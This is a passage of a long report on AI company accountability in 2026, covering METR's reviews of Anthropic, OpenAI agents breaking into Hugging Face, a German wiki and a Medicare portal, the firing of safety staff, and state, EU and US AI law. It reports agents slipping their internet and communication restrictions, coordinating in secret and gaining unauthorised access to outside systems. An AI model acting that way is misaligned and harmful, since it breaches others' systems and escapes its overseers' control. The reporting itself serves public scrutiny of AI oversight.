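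The signatories included both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They could agree that Anthropic is inconsistent without agreeing on what it should do about it, and could still think it more careful than its competitors. Mowshowitz had written three weeks earlier that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment", which seems about right. The February change is good evidence that Anthropic is insufficient. It is little evidence about whether Anthropic is the best of the alternatives, since the other companies had not made a promise to stop and kept it at serious sacrifice either.

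### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), but they did not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no single company or country can slow things down by itself.

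akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the public list of signatories that day. It had 1,134 entries, of which 267 were anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, with 18 working elsewhere. Two days later the total had reached 1,273, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026).

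Amodei signed as Anthropic's chief executive. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, also signed. Altman supported the idea the next day, telling reporters that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials. OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company said in a statement that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if AI speeds up the development of new models enough (quoted at more length in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

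*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories asked Washington to help build tools for slowing AI down "if it ever becomes necessary". They promised nothing about what they or their employers would do in the meantime, so any of the companies could have trained its next model at full speed without breaking its word.

Amodei's signature is consistent with what Anthropic did in February. In a prisoner's dilemma, the term used in the Axios headline, each side does better if everyone holds back but does worst if it holds back alone. A company in that position might sensibly refuse to stop by itself and still agree to slow down if the others do. But it would need a way to check that they had slowed down, and until the companies make such an agreement, nothing obliges any of them to hold back.

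In a letter of 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier companies to "immediately establish" a mutually agreed framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). A week later Altman told Fortune that he would have no problem standing up to investors if he needed to pause or stop AI development, and alluded to a pact with other companies (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). That promise depends entirely on Altman's own judgement of when a stop is necessary.

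That month, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He called this the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable, and committed Anthropic to it whether or not the other companies followed.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's claims for about a year by then. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk from misaligned models was very low, and Anthropic published METR's independent review alongside it. Early in 2026 METR also ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants, but not xAI.

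In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low". Anthropic then planned a revised public version. This was a modest success for outside review, which led the company to reconsider the text of a report it had already published.

METR's review of the August report's section on misalignment came out on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but none of its conclusions.

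METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, and that as of July the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. But it thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This is worrying because Anthropic is working hard to make its models more capable, which would remove the main reason METR judged the risk to be low.

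Jurkovic and colleagues also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If those methods would have given a dangerous model much the same rating, a "low" rating is weak evidence that the model is safe. Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so people who could read only that version got a rosier picture, as they had with the speed-up of 1.97.

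Anthropic deserves some credit. It raised its own estimate from "very low" to "low" after its models attacked outside systems during tests, as SiliconANGLE reported. It also voluntarily disclosed several embarrassing things that a company that only wanted to look safe would probably have left out. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and a production training run in which the company directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour.

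Having to show its records to an outsider also helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed. In July, it searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident, from January (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)).

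### Access by invitation

Anthropic kept Amodei's promise about outside evaluators within about a month. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that from 15 October six METR staff had nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, along with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

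On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had given METR extensive internal data for the study. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on it thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained in the report that it did so to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

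That is a respectable reason for the redactions, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research at Anthropic would be very useful to its rivals, and publishing it might make the race faster. But the redactions leave the public taking METR's word instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement, because METR does not sell AI models and was free to say that the redactions existed. Still, outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning.

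The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority there that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

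METR's record is the best reply to the charge that it is too close to Anthropic, since an organisation that wanted to please the company would hardly have called its risk report far from adequate. But Gyges is right about authority. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and it cannot delay a release or halt a training run. Withdrawing the invitation would be embarrassing and might well alarm the staff, but a chief executive who was sure he was right could accept that.

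Even an evaluator with legal powers would have trouble checking the companies' claims about risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued in September that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because the companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Anthropic's threshold for automated research does include a number, but even with extensive access to the company's internal data, METR could say only that the models had plausibly crossed it.

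## Rogue agents and dismissed safety staff, summer and autumn 2026

Outside evaluators depend on a company's own employees to explain its records, and those employees are usually the first to see something go wrong. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was training and testing AI agents (models that work through long tasks without a person directing each step), some of the agents broke into other organisations' systems. Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. That autumn the company dismissed three of its safety staff, two of whom had helped investigate the most serious break-in.

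### The warnings before July

OpenAI had meant to keep many of these agents off the internet and out of contact with one another. In late May an internal team saw an agent break both restrictions. OpenAI made this public three months later in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). According to the company, the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

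A second warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and worked out that the agents were passing messages. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. About a week later, the agents caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal services. Staff took it offline, closed the gaps and restarted the tests on 7 July.

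Nothing public suggests that anyone hid these warnings from Altman. The people who noticed the agents' behaviour apparently did not successfully explain its significance to those running the response.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. On 16 July it announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a system of autonomous AI agents had carried out the entire attack. The company did not yet know whose agents they were.

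OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had taken any of its data. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own network led its staff to the agents. The following day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted the company again, and realised that both companies were probably investigating the same intruder. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July and said that the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its review.

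OpenAI publicly admitted what had happened one day after discovering it, which is quick. It had little to gain from silence, because the victim had already gone public and was looking for the culprit. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. At the time, it was monitoring much of its other internal work, but not these tests.

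More cases emerged over the next few weeks. OpenAI reported that during the attack its agents had also used accounts on four other services. It then disclosed incidents in tests run by outside evaluators. The testing company Irregular had told OpenAI on 29 July that a set-up error in one test had let OpenAI's models onto the public internet. Anthropic's models had got into outside systems too. The Decoder reported that METR called for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent investigators to examine the causes of the most serious ones.

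### Six days of outside investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to look into the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

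The terms gave METR some independence. It took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, but METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

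OpenAI also set the scope, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the company's own investigation process. The outsiders therefore studied what the agents did and why, but not who at OpenAI had known about the warnings or why nobody had acted on them. The public has only OpenAI's account of those points. That account is fairly candid, since the company volunteered that it had missed warnings in May and June, but an independent investigator would have asked for names, messages and reasons.

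METR also admitted to its own conflict of interest. Its investigators knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they wrote that this had affected judgement calls about drafting and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have had less reason to worry about being invited back.

Members of Congress had little more success getting information from OpenAI. Representative Greg Casar (2026) asked the company in August for the agents' logs, and on 2 September he called its reply "insufficient" because it had not released them. A week later Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman about evidence that the agents' activity was more extensive than the company had disclosed. He also cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures.

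### A German wiki and an Australian health portal

Some of that evidence concerned DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. On 4 September, outside researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts there by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company had kept quiet about the wiki for weeks.

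Australia waited longer. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. It had already tried and failed to do the same at another Australian health agency.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, while reviewing past training and test runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. It said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and it offered a briefing.

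The agency was also slow. Its staff opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Staff first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting.

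But OpenAI had taken 83 days to send the email, and had known about the breach for the last four weeks of that time. It said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The delay left a government system exposed because the agency did not know there was a flaw to fix. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained that the company had taken too long.

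Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister for part of September, met Altman that month and said Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known that his company's software had broken into one of the government's systems.

OpenAI disclosed incidents quickly when the victim had already raised the alarm, but slowly when nobody outside the company had noticed. Its new framework, which covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between agents, should help with this. OpenAI published its first six reports under the framework on 16 September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It also admitted that it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals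 six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*).

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of the last four "critical" but had taken months to discover and disclose them. The reports are valuable because outsiders would probably never have found many of these cases. But OpenAI still decides how serious each case is and when to publish it, except where incident-reporting laws apply.

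### Three dismissals

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they had worked within the company's norms and that their abrupt removal was making former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter and their posts on social media, which NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes, give these accounts:

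- Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He replies that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI was still working out its rules for an investigation without precedent.
- Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models that people cannot monitor. He says OpenAI complained that he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies leaking anything. The letter adds that he removed sensitive details from what he shared and discussed the work with board members and senior executives.
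- Wang, who helped lead work on safety cases, says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes.

All three deny being the source of an article in The Information about whether people could monitor Astra. They point out that the article damaged their own efforts to reach an agreement between companies.

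They asked OpenAI for three things. The first was to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The second was not to make its models harder to monitor while it relies on monitoring for safety. Developers can currently read much of the reasoning a model writes out as it works, which is how OpenAI reconstructed a lot of what its agents had been doing. The third was to publicly support open discussion of safety and state clearly how staff may work with outside organisations.

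OpenAI says it found a pattern of misconduct. Its statement, given most fully in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), cites a thorough investigation and "clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the three recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

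### What remains in dispute

Both sides agree that OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissals was the handling of information. Both also say they want outside evaluators, models that people can monitor, and an open culture. They disagree about whether the three broke the rules, whether the rules were clear, and whether OpenAI has given its real reasons.

On the second point, each side could be partly right. A company can have a clear general policy on confidential material but no settled policy on what to tell investigators it has just invited in. OpenAI has also described METR's role in slightly different ways. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR when it spoke to Fortune. NPR paraphrased OpenAI as saying that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation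 group, which suggests that such work was part of it.

Wang's case is different because it involves no outside organisation and she agrees that she opened an email she should not have seen. Whether this merited dismissal depends on what else OpenAI found, and the company says each of the three broke its policies more than once. Employers often have good legal reasons not to discuss personnel matters in public, but Balesni has invited OpenAI to put its specific concerns to the three directly, which would not require publishing anything.

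In their first interview, on 23 October, Balesni and Korbak repeated that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, and said that independent safety audits were not going well (Roose and Newton, 2026, *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*). Neither side appears to have published decisive evidence in November or early December. The Safety and Security Committee could examine OpenAI's evidence in private and say whether it supports the dismissals, but there is no public sign that the committee has done so.

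The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. Even if OpenAI had good reasons, a cautious employee who doesn't know them will assume that a long conversation with an evaluator is dangerous. METR would then learn less, despite having the same badge and computer access.

### Robinson's case for nuclear-style safeguards

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned at about the same time and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic, summarised in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Robinson praised his former colleagues but argued that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" and that this method no longer works as its models become more capable. He cited the company's failure to stop its models from going rogue in testing.

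Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that a single human mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. This is close to Toner's argument, because a plant that can withstand any one operator's mistake does not depend on its operators or its boss being infallible.

The alert of 27 June is a good example of what he had in mind. The on-call staff made a judgement call that turned out badly, and no second safeguard made up for it. At the time, employees who were unsure about an alert could let the agents carry on. OpenAI has since changed that default, and responders to the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

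The comparison with nuclear power has limits. Engineers understand how a reactor fails and can calculate how much backup it needs, but nobody can do this for a model that finds a way around the barriers. Nuclear operators also answer to regulators who can shut them down. OpenAI replied to Robinson that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The same week, it cancelled the launch of a new version of Astra that had failed its safety tests, which is some evidence that it meant what it said.

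### Doubts about the strongest models

People still working at the companies had doubts too. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

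It is unclear from anonymous accounts how many people "many" means, and worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. But the companies' answers did little to dispel the concern. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face attack supports that, because OpenAI had never intended to release the model mainly responsible. Keeping models internal would also leave outsiders with less to examine, so the public would depend even more on employees to report problems.

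### What employees asked for in 2024

Two years earlier, on 4 June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had warned of the dangers of advanced AI in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Burga (2024) reported on it in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*. All the current OpenAI employees among the 13 signatories signed anonymously. The group argued that ordinary whistleblower protections, which focus on illegal conduct, were inadequate because much of what worried them was legal.

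They asked the companies to accept four principles, with mixed results:

| Request in 2024 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risks, and no financial punishment for such criticism | Largely granted at OpenAI, which began releasing former staff from these terms shortly before the letter |
| An anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly granted, through internal channels and California's law on frontier models |
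| A culture in which staff can criticise openly while protecting trade secrets | Disputed; OpenAI endorses it, but the three researchers say staff no longer know where the limits are |
| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed | No general commitment from the companies; OpenAI dismisses staff for mishandling information |

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes OpenAI's new internal process for reporting safety issues. This process is relevant to the second request. It might have helped the team that saw the warning signs in May, but it would help less with a concern about the executives themselves.

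The fourth request is the hardest for a company to grant, because no firm wants each employee to decide when its secrets become public, and some AI secrets could help attackers or speed up competitors. But without some such protection, a company can punish a warning as a breach of confidentiality. Korbak, Wang and Balesni do not rely on this principle, since they deny disclosing anything improperly.

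People spoke more freely in some ways after 2024. Most of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day used their names, but signing was much safer because their employers broadly supported the statement.

### What staff can do when the company can dismiss them

Employees are better at discovering a problem than at stopping it. OpenAI's staff saw the agents misbehaving in May, long before any director or regulator is known to have heard about it. Former employees can get lawmakers' attention, as an Anthropic researcher did after resigning partly over the Hugging Face attack. But once people leave, they lose access to the systems they are warning about. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building, after which his knowledge of OpenAI's models began to go out of date.

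One employee, or three, cannot make a chief executive change course if he is willing to put up with the bad publicity, but several hundred can, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 when they forced the board to take Altman back. That revolt had near-unanimous support, a financial incentive and a job offer from Microsoft, and a revolt over safety would probably lack all three. Employees who fear the strongest models disagree on whether to fix them or stop training, and stopping would cost them money.

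Researchers' leverage may also be temporary, because a threat to quit works only while the company needs them. If AI systems fully automate OpenAI's research within 18 months, as the company says they might, a chief executive will be able to ignore such threats at about the time researchers have most reason to worry.

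## What the law requires and who enforces it, 2025 to 2026

A government keeps its power over a company even when the company needs fewer researchers. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that impose duties no chief executive can waive, most of them duties to disclose information. Only the EU's law lets officials take a model off the market because it is dangerous, and lawyers disagree about whether that law applies to models that companies are still testing.

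### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom approved California's law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The main duties fall on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must:

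- Publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.
- Publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, with summaries of their risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part.
- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets.
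- Report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

A catastrophic risk here is a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

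The law makes a formerly voluntary practice enforceable by letting the attorney general sue a large developer that breaks its own framework or misleads the public about catastrophic risk. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of yearly revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales. The company also still writes the framework, so its chief executive can have an inconvenient promise rewritten.

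SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop a release, or to enter a company and test a model. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and must keep the internal-use summaries confidential. From 2027 it will produce an anonymised annual report on incidents. California's attorney general can observe OpenAI more closely under the 2025 restructuring agreement.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes the act as "foundational but limited". The legislature seems to have known the act was limited, because it wrote in the opening findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

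The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been physically hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI's duty to report the attack probably depended on the deception clause. Whether that clause applied is open to argument, and the company makes the first judgement.

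California protects whistleblowers better than it polices incidents. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

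Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about them. Every quarter, they must share the reports with officers and directors, but not with anyone a report accuses. This helps with the problem OpenAI's directors had in 2023, because the chief executive does not decide which of these reports the board sees.

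This part of the law does not list outside evaluators among the people employees can safely speak to. Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over his communication with METR, probably could not have relied on it for those conversations.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a further weakness. It measures the computing power used to train a model, not how dangerous the model is. As algorithms improve, a company can get the same ability from less computing power, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to make its first recommendations on updating the definition.

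### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is nearly a copy of California's law, but its enforcer is better equipped. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original version put broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

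The two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The thresholds for computing power and revenue are also the same. The differences lie mostly in timing and enforcement, as the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, makes clear:

- A company has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred.
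- It must still summarise its assessments of internal risk every three months. It can ask for a different schedule, but the state has to agree.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers, receives the reports. Large developers pay for it.
- The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the Act does not make the model's safety a condition of filing. Nor does the Act give the new office a clear right to examine a model, though the office can write rules and may find ways to ask developers for more.

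The Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York have to rely on general employment law. It also keeps California's narrow definition of an incident. If a company decides that an escape from a test environment does not qualify, it has no deadline to meet, whether the limit is 15 days or 72 hours.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives officials much more power over a model. It covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of SB 53's threshold, so these duties cover some models that SB 53 does not.

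A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets this threshold. It must also test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for these reports of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Providers must publish a summary of their training data, but they give most of the other information to the AI Office in private.

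These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $10 billion in sales, 3% is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

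The Commission does not approve models before release, so a chief executive still decides when to launch. He risks an expensive reversal afterwards, at least in Europe. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the Act, though it probably does little for a researcher in San Francisco.

### The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission had held these powers for less than three months when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their models' break-ins. On 5 December, Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

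On 6 December the European Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The planned investigations concern agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Opening an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law, and it is far from clear that either did.

Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development that a company does before it puts a model on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was being tested and was not meant for release, so on this reading the Act does not apply to the attack, although ordinary laws against hacking might.

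The Act's text gives two reasons to doubt this. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems. The Act also requires providers to reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's *development*, a word that would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. OpenAI could answer that it had planned a sealed test, not a real-world one, and that the duty to reduce risks applies only to models that a company puts on the market. The Commission's case looks stronger for any agents that ran on a model already on sale.

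If the exemption is as broad as some lawyers say, the strongest AI law in force applies to a model only from its release. By then, a model that helps to automate AI research may already have done most of its work inside the company.

### The White House and self-policing

The US federal government has mostly asked AI companies to police themselves. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to curb states' ability to regulate AI. About six months later, he signed another that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

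Trump called the companies' voluntary safety pact of 29 September 2026 "almost a constitution". KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how delighted investors and founders in San Francisco were soon afterwards, and judges that the country was further from governing AI than it had been a few years earlier.

Agencies can start voluntary reviews at once, while Congress might take years to agree on a law, and a company may show more to a reviewer who cannot punish it. Such reviews could be quite useful to a cautious chief executive who wants a second opinion, but one who is confident and wrong can skip the review or ignore the findings.

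An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force. But Congress could override it, and the main federal bill on frontier AI would override much of it.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page draft AI law in June 2026. In July they introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, which the Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) summarises. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts heavier duties on companies that earn more revenue and spend more on AI.

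Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow it. They would also have to report incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours and send it summaries of internal risks about every three months. Loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody got hurt, so a company would probably have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

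The biggest companies, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. The verifier would have a right to unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would examine the company's models, including those it uses only internally. METR has similar access at Anthropic, but by invitation. The verifier would report at least every six months to the government and the company at the same time, so management could not soften the findings first.

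The company would still choose its own verifier. The bill tries to address this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a licence. But it would also make verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct, which removes one reason to be careful.

The most important power belongs to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would work like this:

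1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
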